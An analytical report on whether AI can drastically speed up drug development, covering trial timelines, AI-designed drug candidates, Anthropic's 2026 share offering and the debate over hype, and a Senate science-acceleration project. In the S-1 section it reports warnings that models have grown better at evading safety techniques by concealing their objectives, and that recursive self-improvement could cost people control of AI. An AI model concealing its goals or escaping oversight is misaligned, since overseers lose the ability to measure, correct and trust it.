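Some people in the industry are aiming for a gain of this size. Abhishaike Mahajan works at Noetik, a start-up that uses AI to predict which cancer patients will respond to a drug. In *AI After Drug Development*, he argues that the field is rarely short of interesting ideas for drugs, and that the problem is the enormous cost of testing them. He puts the failure rate of cancer drugs at 95 per cent. If choosing the right patients cut that to 70 per cent, six times as many drugs would succeed. Such a method could also help drugs already in trials, so some of the benefit might come early. Mahajan has an obvious interest in the idea, but he admits that it has not clearly produced results yet.

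If drugs succeeded five times as often and companies ran twice as many trials in parallel, ten times as many new medicines would eventually arrive each year. The table shows how much this would yield in the first ten years, assuming that approvals continue at the old pace until the first of the new drugs is ready and then jump tenfold.

| Discovery | Trials and approval | First new drugs arrive after | Old-pace years of new medicines in the first decade |
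|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 years | 8 years | 8.4 years | 24 |
| 0.4 years | 4 years | 4.4 years | 60 |
| 0.4 years | 1 year | 1.4 years | 87 |

If trials stay as slow as they are now, a tenfold increase in output would therefore yield about 25 years' worth of new medicines in the first decade and a century's worth in the second. With Amodei's one-year trials, the first decade would yield nearly a century's worth, so a large part of the disagreement over his timetable is about how long trials will take. The calculation counts new drugs rather than improvements in health, and many new drugs are only slightly better than old ones.

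It also assumes that companies will want to run the extra trials, and Teslo's example of osteoporosis shows that they may not. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as women do after the menopause, and tests on them predict unusually well how an osteoporosis drug will work in people. In Phase 3, 83.7 per cent of osteoporosis drugs succeed, compared with 57.8 per cent of drugs in general. Yet only two osteoporosis candidates remain in late-stage development.

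Teslo blames the cost of proving that a drug prevents fractures, which are rare and unpredictable. A Phase 3 trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Compared with the average success rate, the higher rate cuts spending on these trials by a little under a third per successful drug, which has evidently not been enough to attract investors. Osteoporosis already has cheap generic treatments, which probably also deters companies. But if such good odds do not attract investment here, using AI to improve the odds elsewhere may not either.

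### Choosing the right target

Whether AI can raise the success rate that much depends on why drugs fail. A drug usually works by attaching to a target, most often a protein that plays a part in the disease. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and Isomorphic's newer design engine, IsoDDE, also estimates how tightly a molecule will attach to one. Both help researchers design a molecule that attaches to its target. But if the target has little to do with the disease, the drug won't help the patient, however well it attaches.

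Some diseases, such as cystic fibrosis and sickle cell disease, have a single molecular cause. An August 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer contrasts them with cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's, in which many cells and organs interact. A breast tumour, for example, sends chemical signals through the blood that prepare other organs for its spread. The article argues that even perfect knowledge of every protein's structure would bring researchers little closer to knowing why this happens or how to stop it.

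Optimists reply that AI could find better targets too, and one drug's history gives both sides some support. In the 1990s, researchers tested a compound called xanomeline against Alzheimer's disease. Dattani and Trefethen recount that it did little for patients' mental decline but unexpectedly reduced their hallucinations and delusions. Researchers then tried it for schizophrenia but gave up because it caused vomiting and stomach pain. Others later worked out that it was acting on similar receptors in the brain and the gut. They paired it with trospium, a drug that blocks its effects outside the brain, and US regulators approved the combination for schizophrenia in 2024.

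The first discovery depended on watching patients, and better molecular design would not have replaced that. But pairing the two drugs took a good idea and some knowledge of the body, and an AI system that had read all the relevant papers might well have suggested it years earlier. Trefethen is quite hopeful about using AI to find new uses for existing drugs. These drugs are often very cheap to make, so the benefits could also reach more people.

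Saloni Dattani adds that finding a drug does not always require understanding the disease. In China, Tu Youyou went through more than 2,000 traditional recipes in search of a malaria treatment, tested dozens of them and isolated artemisinin from sweet wormwood. AI should be able to speed up searches on that scale. But Dattani points out that researchers would still have to test its suggestions in cells, animals and people, and that only a fraction would work.

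### The data that AlphaFold had

AlphaFold's success depended on decades of experimental data. Transformer points out that the system also had a well-defined task and that scientists already knew how to check its answers. Cancer research has nothing comparable, since cancer is more than 200 diseases and a treatment might be anything from a pill to a living cell. Researchers usually have to kill a tumour cell to see what is inside it, so they see it at only one moment and can't follow how it changes. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, gives primate lifespan as an example of something nobody can measure quickly or on a large scale.

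Old records help less than one might hope. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist quoted in the article, says the field has piles of data but doesn't know how to "clean this stuff up and categorize it", and he is not sure that anyone can. Researchers may never have written down some of the most important details.

Claims of success have also gone beyond the evidence in the part of biology with the best data. Dattani quotes the biologist Claus Wilke, who remembers papers giving the impression that several problems in protein design had been solved between 2003 and 2009. Twenty years later, researchers are still working on all of them, and the available methods may not work very well for a given protein.

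Hassabis, by contrast, told Albergotti that Isomorphic's advantage lies in better AI research and "pushing the models a lot harder", and he does not claim to have special data. Jory Bell, who invests in biology companies for Playground Global, tends to look instead for companies with a new way of producing data that nobody has yet.

Some evidence supports Hassabis's approach. Isomorphic tested IsoDDE on the molecular structures least like its training examples. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026), it predicted the position of a small molecule correctly about half the time, twice as often as AlphaFold 3. This suggests that better models can go somewhat beyond their training data. However, the test measured how well IsoDDE predicts the fit between molecules, which is far from predicting what will happen to a patient.

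AI may also make the missing data easier to collect. Mahajan describes how Recursion Pharmaceuticals used to dye cells to make their parts visible in images, a process that usually killed the cells. The company found that its models did just as well without the dyes, and it can now watch living cells change over days or weeks. Old samples can sometimes be used too. Artera AI used tissue left over from other firms' prostate cancer trials to build a model that predicts which patients will respond to hormone-blocking treatment, and the US regulator approved the model.

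Some biotech founders reject the slogan but still expect a great deal from AI. Eric Kelsic, the head of Dyno Therapeutics, told Transformer that AI would not cure cancer, but that it would "absolutely" be a critical part of how people cure all disease. His company designs gene therapies with AI, so he is not a neutral judge. Still, his answer shows that someone can share Hassabis's goal without accepting that AI will achieve it by itself or within ten years.

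### Shortening the trials

Changing what trials measure would save more time than faster discovery could. A surrogate endpoint is an early sign, such as a blood marker or scan result, that reliably predicts whether patients will live longer or feel better. For example, an osteoporosis trial could measure bone density instead of waiting for patients to break bones.

Surrogates seem to attract money as well as save time. Regulators accept them for about 92 per cent of approvals in blood cancers, but for only around half in solid tumours. Teslo cites a 2015 study which found that blood cancers drew 112 per cent more private investment than solid tumours. The study also estimated that every year taken off the path to market increases investment by 7 to 23 per cent.

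AI could help find such markers and check them against past trials. Teslo doubts that this would be enough, because it took 12 years to get bone density recognised as a surrogate even though the science was not the main obstacle. The data were scattered among companies, nobody had much reason to pay for work that would help all of them equally, and the approval process was long and opaque. Surrogates can also mislead. In the late 1980s, a large trial found that drugs which suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack made patients more likely to die.

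Another proposal is to replace some trial patients with simulated ones. Mahajan mentions Unlearn.AI, a company that uses records from earlier Alzheimer's trials to simulate the untreated group. If that worked, a trial might need far fewer volunteers and could recruit them sooner, but researchers would still have to follow the patients who took the drug for just as long.

Teslo would also like the United States to copy parts of Australia's system. Most early trials there can start once an ethics committee has reviewed them and the organisers have notified the regulator, which keeps the power to stop them. People in the industry told her that Australian trial sites can start giving patients a drug in about half the time American ones take. She cares about early trials mainly because they produce the human data AI needs to design better drugs, so more of them would help with the data problem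 as well as the delay.

Amodei also wants reform. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he predicted that many treatments would soon work "really well out of the blue", and asked regulators to avoid excessive scepticism and give promising drugs a faster route to approval. According to Transformer, Teslo wants more and faster early trials, while Amodei wants trials to be less demanding. Both want better endpoints. Teslo's plan looks safer because it would be worthwhile even if AI improved drugs only modestly. Lowering standards of proof would be a mistake unless the drugs really were much better, and it would leave regulators with less evidence to judge whether they were.

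### From a cure to a healthy population

A world without disease also needs treatments to reach everyone who would benefit. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the World Health Organization did not declare the disease eradicated until 1980. Smallpox is still the only human disease ever eradicated. Antibiotics have been able to cure tuberculosis for decades, yet it kills more than a million people a year. Most of the people who die of it do not need a new scientific discovery, though AI might help health workers find patients or plan deliveries of medicine.

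Trefethen lists manufacturing and health systems among the obstacles that drug developers worry about, along with toxic side effects and the price of trials. He also mentions "Eroom's law" ("Moore" spelt backwards), the observation that developing drugs has become harder and more expensive while computer chips kept getting cheaper. A faster supply of ideas might reverse that trend if it led to fewer failures, but it might also send more candidates into trials that nobody could afford.

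Access also depends on the kind of treatment. A pill that factories already make can reach poor countries fairly easily, but gene therapies and organ transplants are much harder to provide on a large scale. If AI's greatest successes are complicated treatments tailored to each patient, more diseases could quickly become curable with little benefit to most of the world.

Incentives also affect which diseases researchers study. Teslo expects money to go to fields where trials produce results quickly, such as cancer, while research on ageing falls behind. Dattani makes a related point about rare diseases, which together affect about 5 per cent of people. Many have a single genetic cause and might therefore suit AI well. But each has so few patients that researchers have collected little data, and AI has little to learn from until somebody pays to collect more.

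Some people cite the hope of cures as a reason to hurry AI development, but not all patients agree. Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer. In a passage that Transformer quotes, she writes that she "will wait a little longer for a cure", even if that means losing her fertility, provided the delay allows people to approach AI more carefully. Other patients, especially those already ill, might reasonably choose differently.

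### AI-designed drugs at the end of 2026

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US regulator by autumn 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI, which last checked its list on 18 November. This is limited evidence against the promise, and doesn't show how good the latest design tools are, because any drug finishing its trials now began them years ago, when the tools were much worse. The failures of a few early AI candidates don't reveal much either, because most drugs fail in trials. By the US regulator's figures, about 70 per cent of drugs pass Phase 1, 33 per cent of those pass Phase 2, and 25 to 30 per cent of the remainder pass Phase 3, so only 6 or 7 per cent of those that start pass all three.

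The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug owned by the Japanese company Takeda. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that a US decision is due in mid-March 2027. In June, zasocitinib beat Bristol Myers Squibb's rival drug Sotyktu in a direct comparison, according to Gardner's *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (2026).

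Approval of zasocitinib would not settle much about AI, partly because people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug. Nimbus discovered it by combining machine learning with physics-based simulations. Zasocitinib also acts on the same protein as Sotyktu, a drug already on the market, so its developers knew that the target mattered in people. Its success is good evidence that computers can help improve a molecule, but little evidence about whether AI can choose the right target for a disease that nobody can treat.

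Rentosertib is a harder test, because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to find the target as well as to design the molecule. In 2025 *Nature Medicine* published the results of a Phase 2a trial in 71 patients with the disease the drug is meant to treat, which scars the lungs. After 12 weeks, those taking 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the placebo group had lost about 20. The groups were small and the trial mainly tested safety, so a larger Phase 3 trial still has to show whether the drug works. If its chances there are those of an ordinary drug, the US regulator's figures suggest that it is more likely to fail than succeed, while the average that Teslo cites suggests slightly better than even odds.

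Isomorphic Labs has raised the most money on Hassabis's promise but has not yet announced a trial in people. Its three funding rounds total $7.7 billion, including $5 billion in November 2026. When it announced that round, the company reported positive results from laboratory and animal studies, and Hassabis said the money would help move the first programmes "towards clinical trials" (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). MoveTheNeedle.news notes that the company released none of the underlying data and did not disclose which drug it would test first.

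In January Hassabis expected the first trials by the end of 2026. Dina (2026) reports in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks* that he would not give a new target when Bloomberg asked in November. He said the company was on track with its submissions to regulators and would have more to announce in 2027. A delay of some months is common in drug development and reveals little about the technology, but it means the company's best evidence is still about molecules rather than patients.

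Hassabis also told Bloomberg that Isomorphic, which has more than 20 programmes under way, was trying to build a platform "to do hundreds of drugs a year". The US regulator approves roughly 50 new drugs a year from all companies. Hassabis could have meant designs or approved drugs. At a 10 per cent success rate, 200 designs a year would yield 20 approved drugs, which would still be remarkable for one company. To get 200 approved, Isomorphic and its partners would have to start trials of 2,000 candidates every year or raise the success rate a great deal.

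Investors may lose patience before the results come in. Bell told Transformer that companies that take millions or billions of dollars on a promise to cure all disease could be "poisoning the well" for others if the cures do not appear. More than $70 billion went into applying AI to the life sciences between 2020 and 2024. Hassabis's decade, counted from the *60 Minutes* interview, ends in 2035. If Isomorphic starts its first trial in 2027 and the drug takes the eight years in the example above, it will reach patients that year.

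## Anthropic's 2026 share offering and the charge of hype for investors

Isomorphic Labs raised its $7.7 billion from private investors. Anthropic made its own promise of cures to public investors in November 2026, when it offered shares to ordinary savers as well as professional funds. It raised more than any company had before in a first sale of shares. Critics had suspected for years that AI companies talk about compressed progress because they need money.

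### Six months from draft to listing

On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. A confidential draft lets the regulator comment on the document before it becomes public. Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion privately at a valuation of just under $1 trillion, according to The Decoder's *Claude maker Anthropic files for IPO with the SEC*. Three days after the filing, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how much Claude was already speeding up its own research.

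In August, apparently weeks before the listing, Amodei responded to investor criticism with a post about public trust. *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) reported his concession that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that they had not delivered.

The public S-1 followed on 26 October. A week later Anthropic added its third-quarter results, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) sets out in detail. Revenue was $17.0 billion, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, but quarterly growth had slowed from 144 per cent to 47 per cent. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) led with the slowdown and the return to an operating loss.

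On 10 November Anthropic offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each and began its roadshow, a series of presentations to investors. Demand was strong enough to raise both the price and the number of shares, and on 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. The previous record for an initial public offering was the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About $79.4 billion was for Anthropic, before fees, and $2.0 billion was for selling shareholders.

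Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The shares closed that day at just over $97, 17 per cent above the offer price, even as American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). That made the company worth $1.75 trillion. The banks that ran the sale have until about 18 December to buy another 147 million shares, which would raise a further $12.2 billion at the offer price.

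### "When AI builds itself"

The June essay, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, argues that AI is already accelerating its own development and could eventually design its successors without human help. Most of its evidence comes from inside Anthropic:

| Figure | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | Share of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026 that Claude wrote | Counts lines, whatever they are worth |
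| 8 times | Code added per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
| 4 times | Output with AI compared with output without it, by the median estimate of 130 research staff | Self-reported, and Anthropic thinks the truth was somewhat lower |
| 52 times | How much faster Claude made a program that trains a small AI model (a year earlier, 3 times) | People fixed the goal and the test in advance |
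| 97% | How much of the gap between a weak and a strong result AI agents closed in a safety experiment (two researchers closed 23%) | The method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models |
| 64% | How often Claude proposed a better next step than a researcher had taken | Covers only moments when the researcher had gone off course, with another copy of Claude as judge |

The last figure is the most relevant to whether AI could run research by itself, and also the easiest to misread. When Anthropic repeated the test at moments where the researcher had made a good next move, Claude's suggestion won only about 20 per cent of the time.

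Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry, objected to what the essay's figures measure. The amount of code is a particularly poor measure of progress. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of eight times as much code, the remaining 20 per cent would be 1.6 times what an engineer produced in 2024. People are unlikely to have typed 60 per cent more code while AI was taking over the typing, so some of the remainder was probably machine-generated too, which is consistent with a footnote in the essay. Later in the year METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so most of the eightfold increase in code evidently did not lead to better AI.

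Favaro and Clark acknowledge much of this. They write that human code review has become a new bottleneck and that staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. They also caution that even if AI could build its own successors, it would still take decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use.

Fortune (2026) left out some of that caution when it reported that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause" just as it prepared to go public. Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of a pause, and they expected Anthropic to slow down or stop if other leading developers verifiably did so too. The business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the essay.

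### What the law asks of an S-1

An S-1 sets out a company's accounts, plans and business risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of the shares can sue if the document misstates an important fact or omits one that it needed to include. The company can be liable even for an innocent mistake. The regulator reviews the document but does not vouch for it, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that claiming otherwise is a criminal offence.

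Predictions are harder to sue over. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. Under that ruling, a company that writes "we believe" can be liable if it does not believe what it says or leaves out facts that undercut it, but not simply because the cures fail to arrive.

The law therefore encourages companies to make cautious promises and many warnings. A company is much harder to sue over a danger it has warned investors about, so its lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of. This makes the warnings in an S-1 rather weak evidence of what the company's leaders fear. Legal protection also explains why the warnings are there, without assuming they are advertising.

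### Cures and catastrophe in one prospectus

Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, collects passages from Anthropic's S-1 and the founders' letter that opens it. The company says it believes AI will "profoundly accelerate" progress in biology and medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. It also warns that people could use AI to design biological weapons, and that authoritarian governments could use it to entrench themselves. It admits that encouraging the benefits and preventing the harms is "to some degree in tension" with the ordinary incentives of a for-profit company.

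Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risk factors in a filing of roughly 300, including a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline. It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called these some of the most extreme risk factors in the history of IPOs.

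Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* anticipated Anthropic's risk factors in September with a mock set, which began by saying there was no guarantee that the company's products would not bring down civilisation. The real ones are odder in one respect, because a risk factor has to describe a risk to the investment. Anthropic warns, in a passage that Carpenter (2026) mocks in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, that a flaw in one model could spread to its successors and compound in ways that are hard to detect. The consequence it gives is that its ability to release useful models might suffer.

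The filing describes recursive self-improvement as both a plan and a danger. On Mowshowitz's reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or getting AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted in November, Anthropic said it expects Claude to discover compute multipliers "entirely by itself", at an increasing rate. These are improvements that get more out of the same computing power, so they would be worth a great deal to a company that spends most of its money on it.

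According to the June essay, full recursive self-improvement might make people lose control of AI, and more time to prepare would probably be a good thing. Readers of that essay may be uncomfortable that investors now learn Anthropic is trying to get there before anyone else. The two positions are compatible if the company is right that a race is under way and that stopping alone would achieve little, but that argument also permits what its shareholders would want.

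### Why critics call it hype

The best argument for the hype charge starts with how much Anthropic has agreed to spend. By early November the company had signed commitments worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, which Rijo says it will pay over about two decades. The share sale covers less than a tenth of that. At the third quarter's rate, paying the full amount would take more than 13 years of revenue, with nothing left for staff or other expenses. The share price also valued the company at about 22 times its yearly revenue at that rate. A popular programming assistant might never justify such sums, but a technology that ends most disease and does much of the world's office work easily could. On this argument, the more Anthropic spends, the more ambitious its predictions have to be to justify the spending.

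The Verge made an early version of this argument in October 2024, soon after "Machines of Loving Grace" was published. The headline of Kylie Robison's article said that Anthropic's CEO "thinks AI will lead to a utopia" and that he "just needs a few billion dollars first". Anthropic was then reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of up to $40 billion. Two years later, the offer price valued the company at nearly 40 times as much.

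The second part of the charge is that warnings about AI also promote it. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who promise a utopia and people who fear extinction both treat immensely powerful AI as nearly inevitable, and both draw attention away from existing harms, such as surveillance and worse working conditions. The charge resembles Vinsel's idea of criti-hype, except that here the company selling the AI issues the warnings itself.

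Critics can cite Amodei's own remarks. In the roadshow video, TechSpot reports, he said that the company that "gets the risks right" would also be the one that society trusts to build the benefits. That presents safety as a competitive advantage, which is most valuable if the risks are large. On the first day of trading, he compared the pace of AI to a driver who used to go at 60 miles an hour and could now go at 200. He said Anthropic might choose to drive at only 90 while it worked out how to do so safely (Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). The comparison promotes both the company's restraint and a technical capability that nobody outside the company can inspect.

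The biotechnology executive Rami Elghandour thought that promising cures in a pitch to investors smelt "of desperation". Doctors and researchers who objected to the prediction mostly made the familiar argument that trials take too long.

In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna treat language models as machines for producing plausible text. That view is hard to maintain now that Claude agents have designed and run their own experiments, as they did in the safety project that Favaro and Clark describe. But Bender and Hanna's argument about who gains from talk of immense power does not depend on the machines being useless, because a company can exaggerate even a technology that works very well.

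### Stargate and "The Gentle Singularity"

OpenAI had linked medical cures to spending on data centres nearly two years earlier. On 21 January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced Stargate at the White House with President Trump and the heads of SoftBank and Oracle. The plan was to spend $500 billion on American AI data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. Altman said that diseases would "get cured at an unprecedented rate". Larry Ellison of Oracle described AI that could design a vaccine against one person's cancer in about 48 hours. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, replied that the partners did not have the money, which Altman denied.

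Ellison's 48-hour claim also presents discovery as if it were delivery, since the vaccine would still have to go through trials. But the setting matters more here, because Altman and Ellison were asking for political support, permits and electricity, not filing a prospectus. A promise to cure cancer is far more useful for that purpose than a forecast of demand for chatbots.

In an essay that June called *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that the "takeoff" had started, and that progress would obviously be quite different if people could do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". Those would be speed-ups of 10 and 120 times, but the sentence is conditional and he did not commit to either. He also said that scientists already reported being two or three times as productive with AI, the same kind of self-report that Anthropic later relied on.

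The two companies faced similar pressures but wrote in very different tones. Altman mentioned the need to solve alignment, but his title describes a gentle transition and most of the essay is reassuring. If alarm is a sales technique, it is a little odd that Altman, one of the industry's best salesmen, used so little of it. The critics could reply that each company picks the tone that suits its customers. That may be true, but it makes the charge hard to test, because if both reassurance and alarm count as evidence of hype, nothing an AI company says about the future could be evidence against the charge.

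### What the money does not explain

A motive to exaggerate is only a reason to check a claim. Anthropic had just as strong a motive to exaggerate its revenue, yet the revenue is in its accounts. Outsiders can rely on accountants and courts to check the revenue figures, but nobody can yet verify a forecast about Alzheimer's disease.

Anthropic's need for money was also less urgent than the totals suggest. Mowshowitz calculates from the S-1 that the company had raised $141 billion over its lifetime and still had $131 billion of it before the sale. With that much in hand, it did not need to make extravagant promises to fund its near-term operations, although it would need far more to meet its commitments over the years.

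Some of the claims are older than the fundraising. I. J. Good predicted an intelligence explosion in 1965, when he had no company to finance. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was announced, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei was working at Google when he and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, though that paper dealt with ordinary accidents and predicted neither extinction nor cures. So the companies did not invent these ideas to raise money. Perhaps people who already held the ideas founded the companies, and investment then gave them a financial reason to keep believing.

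The S-1 itself is the strongest evidence against the idea that warnings are advertisements. If talk of catastrophe sold shares, Anthropic should have put plenty of it where investors would read it first. But Mowshowitz found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, downplays the danger "quite a lot", and is written to make Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. Its 94 pages of risk factors cover everything that might go wrong, and are there largely because of legal requirements.

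Warnings can also hurt Anthropic. They give governments reasons to regulate, and the company lists nationalisation among its political risks. They also help critics such as the Future of Life Institute, which used the company's own announcement about accelerating research to condemn it. People often reply that regulation can protect large companies from smaller rivals, which is true of licences and reporting rules but hardly of a government takeover.

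Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who left Anthropic in September, anticipated the charge of hype. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were both "gambling with our lives" and that his resignation was "not a marketing stunt" (The State of AI). Former employees often keep shares, so he may still have had something to gain. But he was probably not trying to raise the share price by attacking the company's conduct weeks before its listing.

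It is also unclear whether investors bought the shares because of the promised cures. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, quotes Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at Brooks Macdonald, who thought the valuation "too rich for our tastes" because he doubted the size of the market and Anthropic's ability to defend its position in it. An investor could have the same doubts about any software company. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that companies in the AI chip business planned to buy $26 billion of the shares. They have a more immediate reason to invest, since Anthropic spends so much on their products. The offering also set aside 20 per cent for individual investors, who may well have found the promise of cures more persuasive. But revenue has grown twelvefold in a year, which can explain a lot of the enthusiasm even without that promise.

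The charge of hype is much stronger against the wording of the promise than against the idea behind it. In June Favaro and Clark wrote that bottlenecks would still set the pace of most people's lives. In October the S-1 said "potentially curing" and gave no date. In November Amodei told investors that four of the most serious kinds of illness would be relics of the past in less than a decade. Anthropic's evidence about medicine had not changed much in those weeks, but the kind of statement had. A lawyer checks every line of a prospectus, while a chief executive on video can say "I think", and the law gives the company more room to defend a spoken pitch. People speak more loosely than lawyers write, so the difference does not prove insincerity. But an investor who wanted to know what Anthropic was prepared to stand behind should have relied on the S-1.

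### Telling belief from salesmanship

One way to test the charge of hype is to compare what a company tells different audiences. Anthropic's record is mixed, and partly the reverse of what critics would predict. In August, Anthropic claimed less acceleration in its public risk report than it conceded was plausible in the private version. A company that only wanted to impress investors would have published the larger figure. But Anthropic made its boldest claim about cures to potential investors.

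What a company does at its own expense is better evidence of its beliefs than what it says. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, because the company would not let the government use it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that the dispute is still in the courts and that Anthropic expects it to put off some customers. This is good evidence that the company will lose money for some of its principles, but those principles have little to do with how soon cancer will be cured.

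The $895 billion of commitments supports both sides. The commitments give Anthropic a reason to exaggerate, but signing them only makes sense if the signers expect enormous growth. However, they could expect that growth from AI's use in office work alone, and most of the money at risk belongs to other people.

The founders' sales of their own shares will give some evidence of their motives. Existing shareholders sold only 2.4 per cent of the shares in the offering. If the founders sold heavily as soon as they were free to, while still predicting extraordinary progress, that would look bad. But they might also be selling to give the money away, since Amodei said in his January 2026 essay that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth. The pledge weakens the case that they are motivated by personal greed, but not the case that they want the company to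 win. They also don't need to please shareholders to keep control, because they jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters.

Amodei also has a personal reason to care about faster medicine. *At Anthropic’s $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* (Singh, 2026) recounts how, before the opening bell, he spoke about his father, for whom a medical breakthrough came too late. The story was an effective one to tell on the day of a share sale, but he had also told it to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025, before the company had filed anything, and there is no good reason to doubt that he means it.

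But sincerity settles less than either side tends to assume. Amodei could believe every word and still be wrong about clinical trials, and a cynic could be right by accident. The August concession that people should judge AI companies by what they deliver is therefore useful. The deadline for the promise in the roadshow video is November 2036. If trials and approval still take about eight years, treatments that will make cancer and Alzheimer's relics by then must enter human trials by the end of 2028, which anyone can check. If Amodei is right that trials can shrink to a year, the candidates could appear much later, but the shorter trials should be visible first.

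## The American Science Acceleration Project: ten times faster by 2030

Amodei's promise to investors has a deadline in 2036. Two US senators had already set an earlier deadline for American science as a whole. RealClearPolicy's *America's Innovation Slowdown Is in Crisis* (2025) reports that Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, announced the American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP) on 14 March 2025. The project aims to make American science ten times faster by 2030. Amodei's accelerated decade, like MacAskill and Moorhouse's, starts only once much more capable AI exists. The senators set no such condition, so it should be easier to check whether they succeed, provided the speed of science can be measured.

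### The plan and its supporters

The senators want a "superhighway for science" on the scale of the interstate road network of the 1950s. *American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP)*, a page from the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich, divides the plan into five pillars: data, compute, AI, collaboration and process. The United States would build the world's largest collection of scientific data in a form that AI can use, and give researchers access to the world's largest supply of advanced computing. AI "copilots" would take over routine tasks, and researchers would work more across disciplines. The plan would also streamline regulation and automate testing so that vaccines and treatments reach the market "in weeks or months rather than years", with higher safety standards than now.

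The first four pillars mainly concern discovery, and only the fifth deals directly with delivery. The fifth is also the most ambitious, since trials and approval alone now take about eight years.

About 80 organisations endorsed the project, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, several chip makers, the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and many universities. Groups that campaign about the dangers of AI, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode, also endorsed it. Many of the companies would gain from a large public investment in computing, but that does not explain why the campaigners endorsed it.

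People could support the project without believing its target. *What Leaders Are Saying About the American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP)*, also from Heinrich's office, collects 22 statements of support, and only the one from a software trade association repeats the target of ten times by 2030. Jack Clark of Anthropic praised the senators' "efforts to accelerate American scientific progress" without mentioning the target. The Computing Research Association did repeat it in its own announcement, CRA (2025), but was just as interested in the research funding that Congress had promised in an earlier law. The endorsements are therefore poor evidence that people expect a tenfold speed-up, though they are good evidence that people want better research infrastructure.

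### The arithmetic of the target

For American science to become ten times as fast between 2025 and 2030, its speed would have to grow by about 58 per cent a year, assuming a constant rate. Because science would reach full speed only at the end, those five years would bring about 20 years of progress at the old pace. If science then stayed ten times as fast, a century of progress would be complete in 2038.

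On that path, American science would already be more than twice as fast in December 2026 as it was at the launch. For comparison, METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and AI should help most with that kind of research. If science as a whole has not sped up yet, it will have to more than double its speed every year to reach the target by the start of 2030.

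The target is also hard to reconcile with the senators' wish to keep human scientists at the centre of discovery. Under MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, making science ten times faster requires more than 20 times as much research effort. The United States cannot train that many scientists in five years, so AI would have to do most of the research.

It is also unclear what is supposed to go ten times faster. The *ASAP Request for Information* from the offices of Senators Heinrich and Rounds asked how to cut the time from discovery to deployment by a factor of 10. As an example of a measurable goal, it suggested getting a new drug to market in one year instead of ten. Both the question and the example concern how long a single project takes, but "ten times faster" could also mean ten times as many discoveries a year.

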